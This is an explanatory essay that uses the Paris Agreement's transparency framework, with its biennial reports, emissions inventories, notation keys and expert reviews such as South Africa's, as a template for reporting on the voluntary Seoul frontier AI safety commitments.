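# The Paris Agreement's transparency framework as a template for reporting on AI commitments

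## What the Paris Agreement and the Seoul commitments ask of those who pledge

The Paris Agreement is a treaty on climate change that governments adopted in December 2015 under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its members, called Parties, are states and the European Union, and numbered 194 in July 2026. They aim to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each sets its own climate target and plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Each Party then reports on its emissions and progress under the enhanced transparency framework, the reporting and review system that Article 13 established.

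The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that sixteen organisations, most of them technology companies, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. These developers, too, set their own limits. The climate system is a possible template because governments have been working out how to report to one another on climate policy since the 1990s, whereas AI developers have promised transparency but have very few procedures for providing it.

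### A free choice of target and a duty to report

The verbs in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* show the split between pledge and report. Under Article 4, each Party "shall" prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs, with a new one every five years, and Parties "shall" pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them. The article doesn't set how deep the cuts must be, and it uses the weaker verb "will" for ambition. Each new NDC "will" go beyond the last and reflect the Party's highest possible ambition, in the light of its national circumstances.

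Lawyers disagree about how much freedom the Paris Agreement leaves its Parties, and in July 2025 an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice narrowed that freedom. The Court treated submitting a nationally determined contribution (NDC) as an obligation of result, so a Party that submits none is in breach. Pursuing the domestic measures is an obligation of conduct, which means a Party must make its best efforts but does not guarantee that it will meet its target. The Court also read "will" in the Agreement's wording on the content of NDCs as prescriptive, and concluded that this content is not entirely discretionary. Each NDC must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, which the Court took to be 1.5°C.

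The practical effect is doubtful. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) notes that advisory opinions are not binding. In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, the Oxford international lawyer Lavanya Rajamani also thinks the Court stretched the word "will". Eleven of the nineteen provisions in Article 4 use "shall", and where "will" occurs elsewhere in the article it expresses a prediction. Her larger objection is that no body within the climate regime has the authority to assess an individual Party's NDC against whatever standard the Court found. Rajamani was outside counsel for Vanuatu, the island state that led the campaign for the opinion, so she is unlikely to have wanted the Court to fail.

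Reporting has a firmer legal basis. Article 13 obliges every Party to regularly provide a greenhouse gas inventory (an account of its emissions and removals, calculated by agreed methods) and the information others need to track progress on its NDC. That information must undergo expert review, and the Party must take part in the questioning that follows. *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a US policy organisation, describes reporting and review as binding legal obligations. These obligations bind only countries that remain in the treaty, and the United States has withdrawn.

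The Parties set out the detailed rules in December 2018 in UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*. Again, "shall" marks a mandatory rule and "should" an optional one. All Parties must report the inventory and the progress information, and developed countries must also report the money and other support they give to poorer ones. Information on adapting to climate change is optional. Developing countries can claim flexibility on certain rules, and they decide for themselves whether they need it. The least developed countries and small island states can report at their own discretion. For all other Parties, the first reports were due on 31 December 2024, and UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* gives 31 December 2026 as the next deadline.

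The cycle has three stages. First, a Party files a biennial transparency report containing the inventory and the progress information, much of it in common electronic tables. Next, in the technical expert review, a team of trained experts from several countries checks the report against the guidelines and publishes its findings. Finally, in the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress, other Parties question the reporting Party, first in writing and then aloud in a session that observers can watch.

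### "Facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive"

Parties accepted these duties on the condition, set out in Article 13, that they would run the framework in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner", with respect for national sovereignty and without undue burden. The guidelines repeat the phrase as their first guiding principle, and each adjective has practical consequences.

A facilitative review is meant to help the Party report better next time, and to identify where a poorer country needs assistance to do so. The experts note "areas of improvement" but do not pass or fail the Party. Because the system is non-intrusive, they work from the Party's own submission and its answers to their questions, and they visit the country only with its consent. The UNFCCC guidelines also forbid them to make political judgments or to review whether a Party's NDC, domestic actions or financial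 support are adequate. The global stocktake, which assesses progress towards the treaty's goals every five years, is similarly deferential in that it considers the Parties only collectively.

The framework's non-punitive character is clearest when a Party does not report at all. The case goes to the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee, a body of experts that Article 15 created. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), 14 of the 119 Parties bound by the first deadline had still not filed all their mandatory reports by 10 July 2026, a year and a half after the due date. The committee sends such Parties written reminders and offers them a consultation. Twelve Parties with an overdue NDC or report had answered none of its notifications. The members could not agree whether to name those twelve in public and postponed the question to their next meeting. In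 its summary of the year, UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), the committee reaffirmed that it is non-adversarial and non-punitive.

The filing figures suggest that the legal duty has some effect, even though Parties face no penalty for missing it. About 88 per cent of the Parties under the duty had met it, compared with 28 of the 75 Parties that were free to choose whether to report. Small administrations and a shortage of money probably explain much of that difference, so it doesn't measure the effect of the legal duty alone. Still, an obligation with a due date allows the committee to write to Parties about a specific missed deadline.

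### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments belong to a series of international AI summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration on 21 May 2024, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* refers to the then-upcoming AI Action Summit in France, which took place in Paris in February 2025. India hosted the 2026 summit.

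The British and South Korean governments announced the companies' pledges, but these are voluntary commitments by the companies themselves, separate from what governments signed. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The first signatories were nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government emphasised this geographic spread in its press release. Its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

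The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first five fall under Outcome 1, which is that organisations identify, assess and manage risks. Companies promise to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, set out what they will do if a model reaches one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. Outcome 2, accountability, has one paragraph, in which they promise to follow the first five and to assign people and resources to doing so. Outcome 3 is transparency to outsiders, including governments.

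Each signatory of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a *safety framework* by the summit in France. A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. A *risk threshold* is a level of risk or capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might set a threshold at a model being able to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then has to test for that ability and monitor how close its models are to it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer may continue only if it judges that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard would be enough.

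A threshold therefore works for an AI developer roughly as a target does for a Party with an NDC. The pledger chooses it, and others can later hold the pledger to it if they learn enough about what happened. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so long as someone could assess whether a breach has occurred. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. Governments did not supply a common measure either. Their ministerial statement listed factors that assessments of frontier risk "may" include, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* remarked on the statement's lack of specificity.

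### The two transparency clauses

In paragraph VII, the companies promise public transparency on how they carry out the first six paragraphs, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold, as appropriate, with trusted actors such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. Because the promise includes the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can keep it by saying so.

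Neither paragraph sets a format, so one developer can publish a long technical document and another a page of principles, and both can plausibly call the result transparency on implementation. There is no reporting date either, since the only deadline in the text was for publishing the safety framework, and it passed with the Paris summit. The companies also promised public updates, with reasons, whenever their approach changes, but a developer that changes nothing, or does not regard what it did as a change, never has to report again. Home governments may receive more detailed information, but nobody has the task of comparing it with what the company published, and no committee contacts a company that publishes nothing.

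The exceptions for secrecy differ in a similar way. A Party to the Paris Agreement can keep figures confidential, but it has to enter a code in their place in the table, so readers know that something is missing. It can also show reviewers confidential material, which they may not publish. Under the Seoul text, a company decides for itself what is too sensitive to disclose, and it does not have to indicate that it has left something out.

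When the Seoul commitments were written, few developers had a safety framework to report on, and a rigid template might have entrenched bad practices. The signatories acknowledged this when they wrote that the science was still evolving. Whether each of them kept its commitments is a separate question.

### Five ways for a report to fail

Parties built the climate system for states and emissions, so copying all of it for AI commitments would make little sense. It is more useful to take a bad report and ask who would notice the problem. The examples in this table are invented, but together they cover the main ways a report can go wrong.

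| The report is | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A Party files no biennial transparency report by the deadline. | A developer publishes a safety framework and never reports on whether it followed it. |
| Incomplete | The inventory leaves out a source of emissions that exists in the country. | The developer leaves out a severe risk that its framework covers. |
| Inconsistent | Two parts of the report give different emissions for the same year, or the method departs from the agreed rules. | The developer tests a model against a different threshold from the one in its framework. |
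| False | The Party reports lower emissions than the country produced. | The developer reports that a safeguard blocks misuse when it does not. |
| Inadequate | A full and truthful report describes a target far too weak for the temperature goal. | A full and truthful report describes a threshold so high that a dangerous model stays below it. |

"False" covers honest mistakes as well as deceit, because a wrong figure misleads the reader either way. False reports are also harder to catch than the failures above them in the table. A careful reader who has the deadlines, the reporting rules and the earlier reports can spot many missing, incomplete or inconsistent reports. Showing that a report is false requires evidence that did not come from its author, such as an independent measurement or direct access to what the report describes.

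Inadequacy is a different problem, because the facts may all be right while people disagree about what would be enough. The guidelines' guiding principles include accuracy, completeness and consistency, but not adequacy. Climate reviewers are not allowed to judge adequacy, even though the International Court of Justice has now found that the law requires it.

The test for each stage of the climate cycle (the report with its tables, the expert review and the questions from other Parties) is whether it would expose a report that is missing, incomplete, inconsistent, false or inadequate.

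## National climate reports and their common tables

A biennial transparency report consists of a narrative document, an inventory document explaining how the Party calculated its emissions, and two sets of spreadsheets, which are the common tables. The common reporting tables hold the inventory, and the common tabular formats hold the figures on progress and support. According to UNFCCC's *Biennial Transparency Reports*, only compilers the government has nominated can use the web application that generates the tables. Anyone can read the full report on the UNFCCC website after the government submits it.

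The 2018 guidelines, formally decision 18/CMA.1, divide the contents into five parts.

| Part of the report | Who "shall" report | Who "should" report |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas inventory | Every Party | |
| Progress on the nationally determined contribution (NDC) | Every Party | |
| Climate impacts and adaptation | | Every Party |
| Support provided to developing countries | Developed countries | Other Parties that give support |
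| Support needed and received | | Developing countries |

The exemption for the least developed countries and small island states covers all five parts. Other countries have some softer rules within the mandatory ones. For example, a Party "shall" use the inventory methods in the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, but "should" make every effort to use the recommended method for its largest sources.

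Many countries reported on optional subjects. Of the 101 reports filed by mid-April 2025, 91 had an adaptation part, according to UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), the treaty secretariat's synthesis of the first round. Most developing countries also described the support they needed and had received. Both subjects help a government make its case for money, which is probably a better explanation for their popularity than the wording of the rules.

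### From coal burned to tonnes of carbon dioxide

Governments mostly calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. For each source, the compilers take a figure for how much of something happened, called activity data, and multiply it by an emission factor, the amount of gas that each unit releases. Suppose a country's power stations burn coal containing 10,000 terajoules of energy, and each terajoule releases 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the IPCC's default value for ordinary bituminous coal:

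10,000 terajoules × 94.6 tonnes per terajoule = 946,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide

The compilers repeat this kind of calculation for seven gases across energy, industrial processes, agriculture, land use and waste. They convert gases other than carbon dioxide into carbon dioxide equivalent according to how much each warms the planet over a century, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The series must start in 1990 and end no more than two years before filing. Compilers report emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping separately, outside the national total.

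IPCC methods come in three tiers. Tier 1 uses a default emission factor, as in the example. Tier 2 typically keeps the same multiplication but replaces the default with a national value, perhaps from laboratory tests of the coal the country's power stations burn. If the tests gave 92.0 tonnes per terajoule, the result would fall to 920,000 tonnes. Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants. Better methods cost more, so the rules concentrate them on *key categories*, the sources that matter most to the total or its trend.

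To find the key categories by size, compilers rank all sources from largest to smallest and work down the list until they have covered 95 per cent of emissions. If power stations produce 40 per cent of a country's emissions, road transport 25, cattle 15, cement 10, landfills 6 and small sources the remaining 4, the running total is 40, 65, 80, 90, 96, so the first five are key. A developing country that needs flexibility can stop at 85 per cent. In this example it would stop at cement, so landfills would not be a key category, and the country could keep estimating their emissions by the crudest method without having to justify the choice.

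If the country adopted the factor of 92.0 this year without revising its old figures, its coal emissions would appear to fall by 2.7 per cent although its power stations burned the same amount of coal. When Parties improve a method, they therefore have to perform *recalculations*, which means applying the change to earlier years, explaining it and showing its effect on the trend. Two successive reports may give different figures for the same year, and the later report should include the explanation.

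The guidelines also require parties to estimate how uncertain their figures are. Parties should calculate carbon dioxide from fuel a second time, from the top down, and report how far the two results differ. This second calculation starts with the fuel the country produced and imported, then subtracts what it exported or stored. The comparison can reveal fuel that the sector-by-sector count missed. However, both calculations use the government's own statistics, so the comparison will not reveal an error common to both.

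A wrong activity figure can pass all of these checks. If a country enters 8,000 terajoules when the true figure is 10,000, its emissions estimate will be 189,200 tonnes too low, even though the table is complete, the multiplication is correct and the result may be consistent with every other table in the report. Finding such an error takes evidence from outside the report, such as atmospheric measurements, which have contradicted some inventories.

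### Five ways to explain an empty cell

When a Party has no number for a cell of its inventory, the UNFCCC's guidelines require it to enter a notation key rather than leave the cell blank.

| Key | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Not occurring | The country has no coal mines, so it has no methane from coal mining. |
| NE | Not estimated | Old oil wells probably leak methane, but nobody has calculated how much. |
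| NA | Not applicable | The country makes cement, but the chemical reaction releases no methane. |
| IE | Included elsewhere | The compilers counted a steelworks' generator under public power stations. |
| C | Confidential | The country has one producer of a chemical, and the figure would reveal its output. |

Without limits on its use, NE ("not estimated") would let a Party hide emissions. A Party may treat a source as insignificant and mark it NE only if the source is likely to emit less than 0.05 per cent of the national total, excluding land use, or less than 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. For a country that emits 200 million tonnes a year, the cut-off is 100,000 tonnes. Together, the sources omitted as insignificant must stay below 0.1 per cent of the national total. Once a Party has estimated a source that continues to emit, it must keep reporting it and can't return to NE to avoid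 an unfavourable number. It must also explain any gaps in the text of its report.

The notation keys work well when a Party reports its gaps honestly. A Party that enters NE (not estimated) admits that emissions may exist, and a reader can ask about them. If it instead enters NO (not occurring) for a source it does have, the table no longer shows that anything is missing. Outsiders then need some knowledge of the country to notice the omission, but often not much. Trade statistics or a list of factories might be enough. Readers also cannot check a confidential number that the Party has withheld or folded into a larger total.

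### Progress on indicators that the Party picks

The progress tables are less standardized than the inventory tables because NDCs vary so much. One government promises an absolute cut in emissions, another a cut per unit of economic output, and a third a certain area of new forest. Under paragraph 65 of the guidelines, each Party selects its own indicators, which may be numbers or qualitative descriptions, as long as they are relevant to its NDC.

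For each indicator, the Party gives a starting value and the value for every reporting year since implementation began, then compares the latest value with the starting one. It must also define its terms, describe its methods and explain any inconsistency with its inventory. The Party reports all this in a *structured summary*, the central table of the progress part. In the target year, the Party itself assesses whether it has met the target.

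In a hypothetical case, a Party has promised to halve its emissions from 200 million tonnes and now reports 150 million. Before its next report, its compilers find that they have underestimated leaks from gas pipelines, by more in recent years than in the base year, so they recalculate the whole series.

| Million tonnes | As first reported | After recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 200 | 210 |
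| Target (half of the base year) | 100 | 105 |
| Latest emissions | 150 | 165 |
| Cut so far | 50 | 45 |
| Cut needed in total | 100 | 105 |
| Share of the target achieved | 50% | 42.9% |

The country's real emissions are the same in both columns, but the Party now knows more about them, and its remaining task has grown from 50 to 60 million tonnes. If the Party had instead promised to reach 100 million tonnes regardless of the base year figure, the target would not have changed and the share achieved would be 45 out of 110, or 40.9 per cent. Readers can work this out only if the Party reports the base year, the latest year and the type of target together, which is the purpose of the summary.

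Progress is hard to judge for some types of target. Many developing countries promise to keep their emissions below a baseline scenario, a forecast of what they would emit without climate policies. Suppose such a Party emitted 200 million tonnes in its base year and emits 220 million today, against a forecast of 240 million for today. It is on track because it is below the forecast, even though its emissions have risen by 10 per cent. A peaking target is even harder to track, because the Party usually names only the year in which its emissions will stop rising. The UNFCCC secretariat concluded that it could assess whether a Party had achieved such a target, but not its progress towards it.

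Because each Party chooses its own indicators, one reporting system can cover every kind of pledge, but Parties are harder to compare. The indicators also do not measure how ambitious a pledge is.

Projections could give earlier warning. Parties must publish a forecast of emissions under the policies they have already adopted, reaching at least 15 years beyond the next year that ends in zero or five. But the guidelines forbid using these forecasts to assess progress on an NDC, unless the Party has made one of them its baseline. Readers outside the process can still make the comparison, as Moosmann (2025) did for several large economies in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*. The paper found that the United States, the European Union and Japan all projected substantial cuts but would need further measures to meet their 2030 targets.

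### Flexibility that reviewers may not question

The guidelines specify how much each rule can be relaxed for a developing country that claims flexibility. For example, a Party may report three gases instead of seven, or begin its annual series in 2020 if it also covers the reference year or period of its NDC. It may discuss uncertainty in words where it lacks the data to quantify it, and it may leave out projections. In the common tables, the code FX shows where a Party has used this flexibility.

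The Party judges its own needs, but it must name the provision, briefly explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will improve. Reviewers may not question the decision or whether the Party lacks the capacity. This avoids an awkward inquiry into a government's competence, but it also means that reviewers cannot challenge a country that could do more and would prefer not to.

By mid-April 2025, 47 of the 66 developing countries that had filed a report had used at least one of the twelve flexibility provisions. Some countries had a clear reason. Guinea-Bissau, one of the world's poorest countries, reported three gases with simplified methods and held weekly meetings to resolve data problems, according to UNFCCC's *Regional hands-on training workshops of the Consultative Group of Experts* (2026). But Moosmann's list of filings shows that China and Brazil used flexibility to omit projections,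 though both very likely have people who can model their emissions. In nearly half of all cases, the Party gave no date for improvement. The guidelines require this date, so reviewers can at least point out when it is missing.

### Who filed, and when

Moosmann counted 86 first reports just after the deadline of 31 December 2024, 73 of them from the 120 Parties that were required to file. UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025) reported 88 on time and another 22 in the first nine months of 2025. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries' First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026) put the total at about 132 by March 2026, and UNFCCC counted 134 on 31 July. Roughly two-thirds of the reports filed so far were therefore on time.

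These counts depend on what qualifies as a report. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) counted 105 Parties as of late February 2025. The UNFCCC's synthesis, with a cut-off seven weeks later, counted only 101 reports, but 109 Parties that had submitted at least one component. Uzbekistan submitted only the inventory chapter at the deadline, with the rest to follow. The European Union filed its report without the common reporting tables, although it had published detailed inventory data elsewhere in April 2024.

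Among the large emitters, China filed on the last day, and Russia, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia also met the deadline. South Korea and Saudi Arabia missed it but had filed by mid-April 2025. India still had not filed by then, though on deadline day it had submitted an older type of comprehensive report that developing countries file under the 1992 climate convention.

The United States, one of the largest emitters, met the deadline in full. It had submitted its first report, the inventory and the tables on progress and support by 23 December 2024, four weeks before Donald Trump returned to office and ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. It is not on the UNFCCC's list for the second round and, as things stand, does not have to submit a second report.

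Second-round reports are due at the end of 2026. By 20 May, 38 Parties had submitted their inventories, but none had submitted a full report. Nearly all of the 38 are on the climate convention's list of industrialised countries, which have long experience of compiling detailed inventories. On 8 August, Colombia became the first Party to submit a complete second report, according to UNFCCC's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report* (2026).

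### What reporting costs a government

UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), prepared by the secretariat before a June 2026 meeting in Bonn, compiles what governments had said about preparing their first reports. It draws on ten submissions from countries and groups of countries, and on the reports of 91 developing countries. More than twenty Parties said they depended on a handful of trained people, so a country could lose much of its expertise if one person resigned. Many had hired international consultants to compile the inventory or model future emissions. These consultants leave when the project ends, but the country has to report again two years after its first report.

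Funding is similarly intermittent. The main source is the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries. Parties complained of long waits between applying for money and receiving it, and of procedures that differed among the agencies handling the grants. The facility provided about $14.9 million for reports by Commonwealth members, but the Commonwealth Secretariat found that payments to small island states and the least developed countries were often late and too small. Only 23 of the 56 Commonwealth members submitted their reports on time.

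Parties underestimated how long the common tables would take to fill in. The IPCC's inventory software and UNFCCC's reporting tools use different names for some categories, and data are hard to transfer between them. UNFCCC was still changing its tools in December 2024, the month of the deadline. One group of Parties observed that the tools suit large emitters better than small islands, whose staff spend scarce time fitting tiny quantities into categories designed for an industrial economy.

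Reporting progress on NDCs was difficult for different reasons. Many Parties wanted standard indicators, but there were none because each Party had the right to choose its own. Some had set their targets using data and methods that no longer matched their inventories, so they could not easily measure their progress. Others could not get emissions data from private firms that considered it commercially sensitive.

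Complaints about category names and software updates are too specific to be mere bargaining, even though governments asking for more money have an incentive to dwell on their difficulties. The pattern of late filing is also consistent with these complaints. However, capacity does not explain everything. Mauritius completed its report in five months through careful planning, and Guyana was the second country in the world to file. Lack of skill is also an unconvincing explanation for India, given the report it filed in the older format.

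### What the first reports added up to

The secretariat's synthesis covers reports from countries that produced about three-quarters of the world's emissions in 2020. Among the 81 Parties with comparable figures, emissions excluding land use rose by 15.6 per cent between 2005 and 2021. Parties listed 4,816 climate policies and actions, but estimated the emissions saved by fewer than half of them. They estimated savings already achieved for 655, about one in seven.

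Projections from 30 Parties, counting the European Union as one, indicate that their emissions would fall by 8.0 per cent between 2020 and 2030 under existing policies, and by 11.5 per cent with the policies that governments were still planning. These Parties account for less than a third of the world's emissions. China and Brazil had omitted projections and India had no report in the sample, so the figures are weak evidence of the global trend.

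Climate finance reports can be checked against each other because the giver and the receiver can both record the same payment. Thirty-seven Parties reported providing or mobilising an average of $63.17 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, and 49 developing countries reported receiving a total of $60.84 billion. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that the reports agree, because one is an annual average and the other is a total. Many recipients also have no central record of the finance they receive, and developing countries pointed out that climate finance has no standard definition. Two governments can therefore describe the same loan differently while both following the rules.

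The secretariat examined 79 Parties, again treating the European Union as one, and found that 50 of them, with 58.6 per cent of global emissions, had made progress on their NDCs. This will probably be the most quoted result. Ten had moved further from their targets or used up an emissions budget too quickly, eight had mixed results, and eleven could not be assessed. Of the 50, 19 had baseline targets, so they were counted as making progress because they emitted less than a forecast, whether or not their emissions had fallen. For most targets, the evidence also covered at most two years of the target period, 2021 and 2022, when economies were recovering from the pandemic. UNFCCC acknowledged this second limitation and called the result an initial picture.

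The structured summary should have made this exercise simple, but 20 of the 79 Parties omitted it or left every cell blank, so the secretariat's staff had to search the narrative text for the figures. They could not assess eleven Parties because the indicators or starting values were absent or inconsistent. The staff did not fill the gaps with outside data. Expert reviewers are responsible for asking each Party for the missing figures, and they can make a finding about the omission but cannot complete the table themselves.

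## How expert teams review the national reports

After a Party files its report, the UNFCCC secretariat organises a technical expert review. Under the UNFCCC's 2018 guidelines, the reviewers have five tasks. They check the report against the reporting rules, consider the Party's progress on its NDC, consider the support it has given if it is a donor, identify areas of improvement, and help developing countries work out which skills and systems they lack. They review the adaptation section only if the Party asks.

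South Africa's review is useful to follow because the country depends heavily on coal and its officials were fairly open about weaknesses in their data. The outcome is in the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2025). The reports on other Parties have the same title.

### Seven experts in Pretoria

South Africa submitted its report on 20 December 2024, but trouble with the online reporting tool delayed its inventory tables until 27 January 2025. The secretariat chose a team from a roster of experts nominated by governments and some intergovernmental organisations. Experts must complete a training programme before serving, and they act as individuals, not as representatives of the government that nominated them. Each team needs a specialist for every significant sector of the inventory, as well as people who understand climate policy.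 A team cannot review the same Party twice in a row.

The seven experts who reviewed South Africa's report came from Belgium, Denmark, Egypt, Japan, Kenya, Malawi and Zimbabwe. Every team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. On this team, they were the experts from Belgium and Egypt. Lead reviewers coordinate the questions to the Party and try to ensure that all teams treat countries alike. They must also give priority to issues from earlier reviews, so a problem a Party ignores should come up again.

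The guidelines set a timetable around a single review week. For South Africa, that week was 12 to 16 May 2025, which gives these latest dates for each step:

| Step | Time limit | Latest date for South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat and Party agree on the review week | 14 weeks before it | 3 February 2025 |
| Secretariat appoints the team | 10 weeks before | 3 March |
| Team sends its first questions | 4 weeks before | 14 April |
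| Team gives the Party its draft findings | End of the review week | 16 May |
| Team sends the Party a draft report | 2 months after | 16 July |
| Party comments | 1 month later, or 3 months for a developing country that needs them | 16 August or 16 October |
| Team completes the final report | 1 month after the comments | 16 September or 16 November |

The review should take no more than 12 months. South Africa's final report came out on 15 August 2025, well ahead of the limit. The preparation was less orderly, because the government supplied additional tables on industrial emissions on 29 April, less than two weeks before the experts arrived.

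A team can ask for more information before or during the review week. The Party should make every reasonable effort to answer within two weeks, and a developing country can take three. If the Party marks an answer as confidential, it should give a reason. The experts must keep confidential material secret even after the review ends, so outsiders can't fully check a conclusion that rests on it.

A country's comments on the draft report can change a finding. The team reviewing South Africa's report noticed that the inventory seemed to leave out two categories of growing pigs, porkers and baconers. Officials at first said that the calculations excluded them. After reading the draft, they explained that the national total for pigs already included both. The team then recommended only that South Africa document how it categorises its pigs.

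### Visits, remote reviews and a check by the secretariat

The Pretoria visit was an *in-country review*, which a Party must undergo for its first report and for at least two reports in every ten years, one of which must be the report that shows whether it achieved its NDC. A developing country that needs flexibility can choose a *centralized review* instead, where the experts meet in one place and may review several Parties at once. In a *desk review*, the experts work from their own countries. This is cheaper, but under the guidelines a Party should not have a desk review more than once in five years, or for the first report after it submits or updates an NDC.

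The least developed countries and small island states may go through a centralized review as a group. The secretariat organised the first for a group of least developed countries in Kigali, Rwanda, in May 2026. At their annual meeting that month, the lead reviewers asked for more reviews of this kind (UNFCCC, *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports*, 2026).

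A *simplified review* covers the inventories that Parties submit in years when no biennial transparency report is due. Secretariat staff do the initial assessment themselves, checking the inventory for completeness and consistency with the guidelines, and send the Party a draft within six weeks. The Party has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat publishes the assessment within another four weeks. The next expert team then follows up on the findings.

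The secretariat carried out simplified reviews of industrialised countries' inventories in 2025 and will do so again in 2027. The lead reviewers asked the secretariat to improve how it detects notation keys that have changed since the previous submission. This would help expose a Party that has changed a source from "not estimated" to "not occurring". They also want the secretariat to test whether artificial intelligence can help assess land data and the narrative inventory documents, which are harder to check automatically than tables of numbers.

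### Recommendations and encouragements

Reviewers attach a recommendation to a finding if the Party has not followed a "shall" rule, and an encouragement if it has not followed an optional one. Flexibility for developing countries complicates this, and teams at first handled that flexibility differently. The lead reviewers agreed on an approach in the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025).

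Some flexibility provisions lower a requirement for developing countries, which must still meet the lower requirement. For example, an inventory should normally end two years before the filing date, but a developing country using flexibility may end its inventory three years before. Reviewers can't fault a three-year gap, but they make a recommendation if the gap is four years. Other provisions make a requirement optional. If a developing country leaves out projections under such a provision, reviewers issue only an encouragement to include them.

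The addendum to the UNFCCC's report on South Africa contains 35 findings. Comparing it with the UNFCCC's report on the European Union, whose review took place in Brussels in February 2025, gives some idea of what is normal.

| Findings | South Africa | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas inventory | 28 | 19 |
| Policies and projections | 7 | 5 |
| Support for developing countries | Not applicable | 4 |
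| **Total** | **35** | **28** |
| With a recommendation | 27 | 23 |
| With an encouragement only | 8 | 5 |

Four of South Africa's 27 findings with a recommendation also include an encouragement. The counts are a poor measure of quality, because one finding may concern a single table cell and another may cover errors in several tables. But they show that a rich administration with a long record of reporting also has much to correct. The European Union estimated the expected emission cuts for only seven of the 54 policies in its table, and replied that the effects of its policies overlap too much to separate. It had also skipped its usual peer review of the inventory because it could not generate the common reporting tables in time.

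### What the team found in South Africa's figures

Anyone who compared the two parts of the inventory could see some of the errors. The narrative document listed 62.6 million hectares of grassland in South Africa in 2022, while the common tables listed 79.3 million, a difference larger than the area of England. Their figures also differed for cropland, total land area and the amount of carbon dioxide that the land absorbed. Officials blamed the size and complexity of the calculation files, and the team recommended better quality control.

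Staff made other mistakes when transferring figures from the national system to the UNFCCC's tables. For nitrous oxide from fertiliser that washes out of fields, the tables implied an emission factor less than a hundredth of the one the compilers said they had used. A reviewer can find this error by dividing the emissions in the table by the activity data. The common format makes such checks quick, although filling it in also caused this error.

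The finding on landfill methane took more investigation. Between 2012 and 2018, South Africa's reported emissions from landfills fell by as much as 33 per cent in one year and rose by as much as 24 per cent in another. Rubbish decays slowly, and the standard method spreads the methane from each year's waste over a long period, so the reviewers doubted that such swings were possible. They examined the government's spreadsheet and found that the compilers had started subtracting methane that landfill operators captured. The public table listed captured methane as "not estimated", so no one could have traced the cause from the report alone. Under the IPCC guidelines, the subtraction should be based on metered data, and South Africa could not say whether it was.

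The reviewers checked South Africa's fertiliser figures against those of the International Fertilizer Association, an industry body. The two sets of figures were close for 2000 to 2009. After that, South Africa relied on estimates and reported the same quantity for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Its figures differed from the association's by up to 107 per cent for 2021 and 74 per cent for 2022. The team did not establish which was right, and recommended that South Africa obtain up-to-date data from a domestic or international source. This is about as close as the review came to catching a false figure, and it depended on another organisation having figures for the same quantity.

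Reviewers can also hold a country to the exact terms of a flexibility provision. South Africa had claimed flexibility for fluorinated gases, a group that includes common refrigerants, and still relied on a 2016 survey and occasional consultations. The team could not challenge the claim, but it pointed out that flexibility does not cover gases that a Party includes in its NDC or has reported before, so reporting was still mandatory for at least two groups of these gases. It recommended that the government collect the data systematically, and officials offered to use import statistics in the meantime.

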